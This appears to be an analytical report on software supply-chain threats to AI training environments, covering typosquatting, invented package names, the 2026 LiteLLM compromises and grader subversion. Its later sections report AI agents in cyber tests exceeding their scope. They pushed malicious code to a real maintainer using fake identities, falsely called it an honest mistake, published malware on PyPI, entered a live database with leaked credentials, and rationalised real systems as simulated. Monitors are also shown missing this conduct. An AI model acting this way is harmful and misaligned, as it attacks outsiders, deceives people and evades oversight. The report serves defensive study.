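The 2021 survey also describes a researcher who uploaded typosquatting packages to several registries, including PyPI, and recorded about 45,000 downloads over several months. Download counts include automated copying by mirrors and security scanners, so fewer than 45,000 people mistyped a name. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of more than 1,200 documented package confusion attacks in six years, a category that includes typosquatting and similar attacks.

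AI developers have been targets too. In January 2025, at the height of public interest in the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, someone uploaded two packages called `deepseeek` and `deepseekai` to PyPI. The security company Positive Technologies found that the packages stole environment variables, where developers often keep the keys to model and cloud services. PyPI soon removed them, after a little over 200 downloads.

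Registries can't just ban similar names, because harmless packages often have them too. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) compared the names on npm and found 326,000 similar pairs, 27,000 of them among names of at least ten characters. The researchers checked 100 of those longer pairs by hand and found a copy of the package agario-client. The copy's publishers had tried to forge its checksum. The researchers concluded that software would struggle to tell attacks from coincidences.

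PyPI blocks some names, but it has few people to do this work. *Bernát Gábor's Recap of the 2026 Python Packaging Summit*, in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, reports that the rate of new projects has more than tripled since 2024, while PyPI has funding for one full-time safety engineer.

An allowlist restricts the installer to approved package names, so it blocks a misspelled name unless someone has approved it. Approving the names would take a lot of work for a collection as large as SWE-rebench V2, and compiling the allowlist from existing build files would copy any wrong names already in them.

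### Names that language models invent

Language models that write code sometimes generate instructions to install packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the invented package names and register them. Anyone who later follows these instructions installs the attacker's package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist, whose names an attacker could register. They had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They collected package names from the installation commands and also asked each model which packages its code required. They then checked the names against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 440,445, or 19.7%, were of packages that did not exist. The average was 5.2% for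 the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. These rates are lower bounds, because a name that an attacker had already registered would have counted as real.

An attacker needs invented package names that come up repeatedly, and many do. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Ordinary typosquatting would miss most of these names, since only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one.

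Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. He checked the package names against the live registries in November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, about the same rate as for the commercial models two years earlier. DeepSeek's open model was no worse than the others. Stronger models released since then may have different rates.

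Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended did not exist. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 48,330 of the 100,896 names it produced.

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, so registering one of them could catch users of several companies' models. He estimates that a comparable search for such names would cost only about $1,160. Registrations have been rare so far, with 25 of 2,282 invented names appearing on a registry within about six months. One of the 25 had contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. His list of shared names was accidentally public during those months. This had no visible effect on registrations, but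 a sample this small could have revealed only a large effect. He also found at least 23 suggested names that had belonged to malware previously removed from registries.

People install packages whose names AI models invented. Security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending `pip install huggingface-cli`, though nobody had registered that package. He published a harmless package under that name, and Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months.

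Checking whether a name exists before installing it doesn't help, because the attacker has already registered it. In the 2026 test of eight models, giving the model a searchable list of real packages lowered the share of invented names from 24.7% to 11.5%. Spracklen and colleagues retrained one DeepSeek model on valid answers only, which cut its share of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7% but also lowered its score on a standard programming test from 51.4% to 25.3%. Npm's namespaces stop outsiders from registering some invented names, including four of the 104 shared names, which were in an existing organization's scope.

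### When the model does the installing

During a rollout, the model may run the installation command itself. If it invents a package name, pip normally reports an error and the model tries something else. But if an attacker has registered that name, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code can run in the sandbox. If the model consistently invents the same name, the attacker's package could be installed in several rollouts of the same task at once.

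Outsiders usually can't query a model that is still in training, so the package names it invents are harder to predict. In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model. But the 104 shared names suggest that an attacker could learn some of the names a model in training would invent by querying public models.

In Churilov's test, 2.2% to 3.4% of responses contained an invented package name. At that rate, roughly 2,200 to 3,400 of every 100,000 rollouts would contain one. If about 1.1% of those names were registered, as in his sample, a few dozen rollouts would contain the name of a package that could be installed, and most of those packages might be harmless. The true figure could be far lower, because his models answered questions without tools, whereas many training tasks come with their dependencies installed. It could be higher if the model is small or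 an attacker registers names in bulk. No training run is publicly known to have installed such a package.

Cutting off the network during rollouts removes this risk, but it also rules out tasks that require the model to find and install software. An allowlisted mirror, a private server that offers only approved packages, allows these tasks and blocks unapproved invented names. It can still deliver malware if an attacker takes over an approved package.

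## What happens when a genuine package is taken over?

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets a program call more than 100 language models through one interface, and it would be on many AI developers' lists of approved packages. Attackers published malicious versions under its real name twice in 2026. Anyone who downloaded the newest LiteLLM from PyPI while it was a malicious version received the attackers' code.

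Many companies also run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that forwards all their requests to language models. The gateway stores the keys to their accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, which makes it a good target for thieves. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that 36% of cloud environments contain LiteLLM. Training environments can contain it too. A grader that uses a language model to judge answers can use LiteLLM to call that model, and agent frameworks can install LiteLLM as a transitive dependency.

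### March 2026: from a security scanner to PyPI

The first attack began with Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Developers often run it in a CI/CD pipeline, the automated workflow that tests, builds and publishes their software.

A group that security researchers call TeamPCP compromised Trivy on 19 March, according to a timeline from the security company ARMO (2026). Two days later the group hijacked a GitHub workflow component for KICS, another scanner, and on 22 March it defaced 44 of Aqua Security's internal repositories. It reached LiteLLM on 24 March, probably as follows:

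1. LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a routine security check.
2. The compromised scanner exposed a token that allowed its holder to publish LiteLLM releases on PyPI.
3. The attackers used the token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, without going through LiteLLM's normal release process.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) presents the Trivy connection as a belief, while PyPI states it as fact. The source code on GitHub remained clean, so anyone reviewing it would have found nothing wrong, as with xz.

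The security company Trend Micro followed the campaign across PyPI, npm, GitHub and two other distribution services, and concluded that TeamPCP had not specifically targeted AI infrastructure. LiteLLM was one of many projects that used the compromised scanner that week, and its users happened to hold valuable keys.

### How the two March payloads started

LiteLLM 1.82.7 had malicious code in `proxy_server.py`, the file that runs the gateway. Version 1.82.8 had the same code there and added `litellm_init.pth`, a file that Python reads every time it starts.

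This changes who is at risk. Suppose a container has LiteLLM installed, but its grader only runs pytest and never calls a language model. The malicious code in 1.82.7 would stay inactive because nothing imports the gateway file, but the code in 1.82.8 would run as soon as pytest started, because that version only had to be installed (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

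Both versions were built to steal credentials. They searched for environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, logins for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's name but wasn't the project's. ARMO found that the malware could also install itself permanently on Linux machines and spread through Kubernetes clusters.

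A programming mistake exposed the attack. According to Trend Micro, the malware kept starting new processes until the machine crashed. The `.pth` file launched a second Python process, which read the same file as it started and launched a third, and so on. The security advisory, posted to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), credits the report to Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch.

Trend Micro thinks the theft would have gone unnoticed without this bug. That may overstate it, since other people might have spotted the strange file or the network traffic. In both this case and xz, the malicious code slowed or crashed somebody's machine, and that person investigated.

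### How many people installed it?

PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two versions. The first user report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and twelve others followed. PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes after the first report, which stopped people from installing it. In total, the malicious code was available for 2 hours 32 minutes.

PyPI used these figures to estimate how many users install whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute. Over 152 minutes, that comes to roughly 258,000 installs, and 119,000 is 46% of them. Allowing for uncertainty in the weekly figure, PyPI put the share of unpinned installs at about 40% to 50%.

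The estimate is rough because it assumes that installs arrive at an even rate all week. The attack took place on a Tuesday, when automated builds are probably more frequent than at weekends. If so, the true share of unpinned installs was lower. The number of downloads also differs from the number of victims, because one build server can download a package many times in an hour.

LiteLLM reported a much shorter exposure of about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI runs the registry. Also, 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, far more than the usual rate for all versions together. Despite this estimate, LiteLLM told everyone who had installed or upgraded the package with pip before 16:00 UTC that day to check whether they were affected.

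People who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because its build files pinned exact dependency versions and did not use the compromised packages.

### How one theft leads to the next

PyPI treats the LiteLLM attack as different from most of the malware it sees, because the attackers put their code into a package that was already popular. Some people who install such a package maintain other packages. If the malware finds their publishing tokens, the attackers can compromise those packages too, and each new set of victims may include more maintainers.

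The same campaign reached `telnyx`, the Python library of a communications company. That malware stayed on PyPI for 3 hours 42 minutes, even though reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine. In May, TeamPCP published version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the library of the French AI developer Mistral AI. Mistral AI had never released a version with that number. According to LiteLLM, the malicious code ran when the package was imported on a Linux machine, then downloaded and executed a file called `transformers.pyz`. The name imitates Transformers, a popular library for running AI models, so the file would not look out of place on a machine used for AI work.

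A worm automates this process. The best-known example, Shai-Hulud, spread through npm in September 2025. When someone installed an infected package, a script searched the machine for credentials. If it found an npm publishing token, it used the token to release infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained. Anyone who installed one of those could spread the worm further. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages.

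A sandbox is unlikely to need a publishing token, so a worm would probably stop spreading there, though its code would still run. The machines that build and publish a company's own packages are more likely to spread the worm because they need these tokens.

### The breach at Mercor

The March attack affected at least one company close to AI training, Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Mercor's products include data for reinforcement learning.

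Mercor confirmed a security breach and told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It said that it had moved to contain the incident and that outside investigators were looking into it. It did not answer specific questions about what the attackers had taken.

Much of the rest comes from Lapsus$, an extortion group that security researchers believe was working with TeamPCP. Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to show internal Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity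 documents, but takes these figures from court filings and the hackers' statements. Lapsus$ has a reason to exaggerate, and the samples, even if genuine, don't prove how much data it took.

How Lapsus$ got in is also unclear. The most likely explanation is that the LiteLLM malware stole a login and somebody later used it, but Mercor has not published an account of the intrusion.

Besides personal data, AI developers worried about Mercor's files, which could reveal how its customers choose training data, how they instruct the people who label it, and what they are trying to teach their models. Wired reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and a Meta spokesman confirmed the pause, according to an article collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Anthropic declined to comment. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*,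 citing Wired, reports that OpenAI continued its current projects while it investigated whether its proprietary training data was exposed.

The Mercor breach is the closest that the LiteLLM attacks are known to have come to AI training. Mercor's statements and the coverage of the breach describe only copied data, and don't mention an altered dataset or grader. However, someone who can read a company's source code and databases may also be able to change them, depending on the stolen account's permissions.

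The wider effects took months to emerge. In August, the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026). *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) adds that the malware may have exposed credentials from hundreds of thousands of CI/CD pipelines. A single employee's password can put a company's domain in such an archive, so these figures show how far the theft reached but not how many companies suffered a break-in like Mercor's.

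### October 2026: the key that nobody revoked

After the March attack, LiteLLM changed its maintainers' credentials, hired Google's Mandiant team to help investigate and built a new release pipeline with stronger security checks. Like `telnyx`, it adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with ones that expire quickly. An attacker could no longer publish a release simply by stealing an old PyPI token.

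The second attacker took over the pipeline instead. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) is LiteLLM's final account, which Wang wrote with the company's security director. It traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when someone committed a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to an internal LiteLLM system for running AI agents.

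Staff noticed quickly, removed the file from the repository's visible history and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key. It still worked for anyone who had copied it, and someone used it 136 days later.

The experimental agent system wrote code and submitted it to GitHub as pull requests, so it needed a GitHub token. It used one belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organization, although LiteLLM could have created a separate account with narrow permissions. On 10 October, the attacker logged in with the master key, took the token and gained full control of every LiteLLM repository. Two-factor authentication didn't prevent this, because GitHub issues such tokens after the user has passed that check.

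Over the next eleven days, the attacker turned this access into a release:

1. **Collecting more identities.** The attacker added workflows to internal repositories that sent out any secrets available to them. These included GitHub tokens from two engineers with maintainer rights.
2. **Redirecting the build.** LiteLLM keeps its release instructions in a separate, heavily restricted repository. The attacker first proposed a change there in the usual way but could not get it approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and push the change.
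3. **Starting and approving the release.** The attacker triggered the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

According to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the incident, the redirected pipeline fetched its code from a repository under `Berri-AI` instead of LiteLLM's real organization, `BerriAI`. The project's own pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious code, so the signature and the stated origin looked correct.

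Step 3 would normally have been harder, because a LiteLLM release usually needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, because it wanted to publish bug fixes more often. Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token, but that would have left another conspicuous entry in the logs, which the attacker had apparently been trying to avoid.

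Some news reports from 22 October say instead that the GitHub tokens leaked through the logs of an exposed LiteLLM server. These reports reflect LiteLLM's early suspicions, which the company corrected the next day. According to Markovic, LiteLLM also said in one of its early statements that a third engineer's account had deleted the workflow records, which left investigators with fewer logs.

Attackers had used a project's own pipeline before. In December 2024, they opened a pull request to Ultralytics, a Python package for recognizing objects in images, and put shell commands in the name of their branch. An automated workflow inserted the name into a command, which caused the shell commands to run. This let the attackers tamper with the build, and the project's pipeline published two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. Days later, they published two more with an old PyPI token. As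 at LiteLLM, the project had left a credential active that it no longer needed.

### What version 1.107.0 installed

The malicious release appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October, before dawn in California, where LiteLLM's staff were mostly asleep. They learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had it blocked by 13:23, 1 hour 44 minutes after it appeared.

The container images took longer to remove because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the image registry. From 11:46 to 14:20 UTC, the tags `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` pointed to malicious images. Users of the official image had been safe in March, but this time anyone who pulled one of those tags received the malware. LiteLLM's private registry for paying customers was not affected.

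*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026), an analysis for the security company SafeDep, describes three extra files in the package. `cook.pth` contained only the instruction `import cook`, which loaded the credential stealer in `cook.py`. The third file, `sitecustomize.py`, started a backdoor. The stealer and the backdoor both ran whenever any Python program started on the machine.

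| Version | What started the malicious code | When it ran | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82.7 | `proxy_server.py` | When a program imported the gateway file | Stole credentials |
| 1.82.8 | `proxy_server.py` and `litellm_init.pth` | Whenever Python started | Stole credentials |
| 1.107.0 | `cook.pth` and `sitecustomize.py` | Whenever Python started, and then every hour | Stole credentials, and downloaded and ran further code |

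The stealer took much the same data as in March, plus browser passwords, tokens for AI coding tools and the provider keys in LiteLLM's gateway database. On cloud machines, according to Cornelißen, it requested the machine's login from the cloud provider's internal service. That login may give access to storage and other services not listed in any file on the machine.

The backdoor kept a process running in the background. Every hour, it read a server address from a file on GitHub, ran the stealer again, and downloaded and executed whatever code the server offered, so the attacker could decide later what to do with an infected machine. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan et al., 2026), also lists remote code loading alongside credential theft. The GitHub account with the address file no longer exists, so the backdoor can't find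 a server, but machines that connected earlier may already have received more malware.

Running `pip show litellm` to check which version is installed would start the stealer again, because pip is a Python program. Cornelißen recommends searching the package folder for the files instead.

Singh compared the release with LiteLLM's public code and found that none of its commits contained the three files. The source distribution of 1.107.0 on PyPI didn't contain them either. The only visible trace was an extra line in a settings file, `data = "cook"`, which told the build tool to copy a folder named `cook` into the finished package. A reviewer who read only the source would have had to notice that line and realize that the folder was missing.

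### What the attackers did with the stolen logins

Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads of version 1.107.0 (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). That is roughly 470 downloads a minute, compared with about 780 in March. The rate may be lower because more users had started pinning their versions since March, or because PyPI and Wiz counted downloads differently.

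Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models they could use. Wiz identified this as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on someone else's account and leave the owner with the bill. This also fits the attacker's actions inside LiteLLM's own systems, where the main target was keys for AI services. By 26 October, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach through this release. Australian police have charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack, but LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker.

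The LiteLLM payloads searched for credentials and tried to stay on the machine, and the October backdoor could also run new code there. The accounts from LiteLLM, PyPI and SafeDep describe no code that looked for a grader or changed a reward, and they report no altered training set. The October backdoor could have delivered such code to any infected machine that was still connected, including one that ran graders, but it is not known what, if anything, it delivered.

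## Have AI agents tried to plant malicious code upstream?

As far as anyone knows, people carried out all the attacks described so far. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the AI developer Anthropic each disclosed that an AI agent had tried a similar attack. Both agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 and were taking security tests. One submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, whose maintainer rejected it. The other published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it.

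Neither agent was in training at the time, but each had a hard task, a sandbox and a route to the internet, as agents in many training environments do.

### The attempt on an open-source project

The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. AISI's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models on two such networks. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent acted against real people or organizations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, most of them from one long run. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. The 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

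The agents used the open internet access that AISI had given them for downloading tools, and didn't break out of their sandboxes. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behavior.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. After permitted methods failed, the agent concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, searched for related projects, and chose one whose developer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted a change containing malicious code and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. An outsider examined the code and warned that it was malicious. The agent called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it, and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never approved the change, and the agent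 continued until it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

AISI learned of this on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert and later found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

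AISI also criticized its own test. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when testing weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough. It never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed their training made this unnecessary. Some task descriptions also mistakenly banned the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with such a description.

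Willison is not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. Those conditions explain much of this behavior, but AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. In 34 of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 had the same internet access and did not target outsiders.

### The malicious package on PyPI

Anthropic found its own case while searching for models that had escaped their test environments. The search followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and on 24 July identified three incidents, one of which involved PyPI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives no date for the PyPI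 run.

The test was again a capture-the-flag challenge, built by an outside company, Irregular. Mythos 5 was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

The model found a document in the fictional company's files with instructions for new developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It decided to publish malware under that name and wait for the company's systems to install it. The attackers who registered torchtriton in 2022 had also exploited a package name that was unclaimed on PyPI. The model spent most of the run obtaining the accounts it needed, then published the package.

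The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's automated defenses removed it. In September, Anthropic said it believed all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

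In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the model had been told it was offline and so mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and also blamed the model's biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue) and recklessness.

The later explanation has better support. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output from the run without its context, and the copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from a real system. During the run, the model clearly recognized such evidence in the output of only 1% of its actions. Early on, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be acceptable, then persuaded itself that this PyPI was simulated. Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training. It believes the incidents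 would not have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

### What if the model knows the target is real?

Both organizations replayed their incidents with other software imitating the internet, so nobody outside could be harmed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's version. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

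Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. But when the researchers paused to ask, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With about four additions, it already gave that answer more than half the time. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would cause harm. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

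When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for saying no. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project's folder, but many human developers have such files too. All the invalid arguments the researchers recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have let the model continue.

These replays began after the agent had already prepared its attack, and that probably raised the rates. Anthropic tested this kind of momentum directly by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

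| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before its next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Hints that the internet was real changed the model's statements far more than its actions. Stating unambiguously that a host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated registry to use instead. A rule in the opening instructions of a task with hundreds of actions may lose its effect, as the reminder did. This is only a guess, since models may give opening instructions more weight, but it is a reason not to rely on the prompt alone.

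### Do newer models behave better?

AISI then wrote 100 simulated security challenges and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. It also examined the reasons models gave for holding back.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
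| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |

Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse with each release. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since a model that stops because of practical obstacles might proceed when there are fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

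Anthropic's replication of the PyPI case produced much higher rates for some of the same models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two organizations counted different actions, but much of the gap may be because Anthropic's task had no solution within the permitted scope. A collection of several hundred thousand automatically built training tasks probably includes some with the same flaw.

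According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may explain the improvement. AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious only because they suspected their behavior was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. In an experiment, adding alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which gives Anthropic's explanation some support. But that test didn't measure attacks, and both explanations could be partly right.

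### How the agents compare with Jia Tan

| | xz | Open-source project on GitHub | Package on PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | More than two years before the backdoored release | At most four days | Between 10 and 34 hours of active work |
| Trust earned beforehand | The right to publish releases | None | None needed for a new package name |
| Fake supporters | Probably several, over months | Several identities within days | None reported |
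| Concealment | Payload hidden in test files and activated by a file absent from git | Poor enough for an outsider to recognize the code as malicious | Expected name, but malware that PyPI's defenses detected |
| What stopped it | A developer investigating slow logins, five weeks after release | People who examined the code | Automated removal within about an hour |

The agent's fake supporters are the closest parallel to the xz attack, but the agent used them differently. Strangers on the xz mailing list pressed Lasse Collin to share control of the project, so that Jia Tan would later need nobody's approval. The agent used its fake supporters to demand approval for the malicious code itself, which invited the maintainer to look at it.

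The agent was impatient partly because of the test. A run with a fixed text limit is too short for two years of honest patches, and the agent needed only a flag, whereas Jia Tan wanted lasting secret access to servers. Nobody has reported an agent that patiently earned a maintainer's trust in order to abuse it. But agents can make many crude attempts with little effort, and an attempt can succeed if a single reviewer is careless. AISI judged that several attempts failed only narrowly, because it was alert people who stopped them, not a technical barrier.

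### A sandbox can harm upstream too

In these two cases, malicious code left the sandbox through its internet connection, which earlier sections treated as a way for malicious packages to get in. AISI had opened the connection for downloads, but the agents used it to post, send messages and submit code. A package published during one company's rollout could end up in another company's grader if that grader installs the newest package versions.

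No such case is publicly known. After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no others of similar severity. Järviniemi and colleagues do list incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, including one OpenAI disclosed concerning RubyGems, the Ruby package registry.

In training, unlike in a one-off test, rewarding an attack would make the model more likely to repeat it. A grader that checks only the flag would give a reward of 1 even if the model obtained the flag by attacking an outsider. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training has already favored models that reason their way to convenient conclusions. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its reinforcement-learning transcripts, but the rate did not rise during training, which is evidence against its environments directly causing the bias.

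Public sites can also connect rollouts that should be independent. In AISI's test, one agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. During training, a rollout could pass on a solution this way, and later rollouts would earn rewards for work they had not done.

Environment operators should therefore test from inside the sandbox which outside systems it can reach. Anthropic and Irregular had both failed to notice the open connection, and the prompt made the problem worse by claiming there was none. Permission to download packages should not include permission to publish them or to post on code hosts, though a sandbox with no outside connection makes this restriction unnecessary.

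Monitoring has to cover the model's actions as well as its reasoning. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, those that reviewed the model's reasoning afterward missed the PyPI attack because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught this kind of behavior.

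## What could a subverted package do to a grader or a sandbox?

A malicious package in a training environment could steal secrets, misuse the machines, change what the model sees in the sandbox, or change the score. The incidents described so far involved only stolen secrets and misused machines. Researchers have demonstrated changing what the model sees on a coding agent, and experiments with deliberately faulty graders show how false scores affect a model.

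| Effect | What the package needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing secrets | To run once where it can read keys or files, and a way to send them out | Incidents, including torchtriton and both LiteLLM attacks |
| Using or damaging the machines | To run at all; to get beyond its container, it also needs a stolen login or a flaw in the isolation | Incidents, including the Ultralytics cryptocurrency miner and the crashes that LiteLLM 1.82.8 caused |
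| Changing what the model sees | To run in the sandbox before or during the rollout, with permission to write files or alter the output of commands | Research demonstrations |
| Changing the score | To run in the grader's process, or to be able to change files the grader trusts | Only argued for packages, though experiments have measured the effect of false scores |

Any package can have the first two effects. A library that colors terminal text can copy an access key as easily as a test runner can. An attacker gains very little from a sandbox with no keys and no network connection. A grader that uses a language model to judge answers is a better target, because it needs a key to call that model.

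The other two effects depend on where the package runs. A package that runs in the grader can change the score directly. If it runs only in the sandbox, it can mislead the model, but it can change the score only if the grader later relies on something the package has altered.

### Why graders are exposed

A grader's verdict usually depends on several packages. In a coding task, a test runner such as pytest finds the tests, runs them and reports which ones passed. In a math task, code extracts the final answer from the model's text, a parser turns it into an expression, and a numerical or algebra library compares it with the reference answer. A mistake in any of these can change the reward even if the tests and the reference answer are correct.

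Packages with no part in the scoring can interfere too, because Python doesn't isolate packages in the same process from one another. Any of them can replace another's functions while the program runs, a technique called monkey-patching that test tools often use for good reasons. A logging library could use it to change how a comparison function behaves. With a `.pth` file, the library wouldn't have to be imported to do this.

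Running the grader as a separate process doesn't help if it relies on files that untrusted code can change. Harbor's grader, for example, writes the reward to a file in the model's own container. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten benchmarks for AI agents and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks, in some cases because the grader shared an environment with untrusted code. They were imitating a cheating model, but a malicious package in the same container could have similar access.

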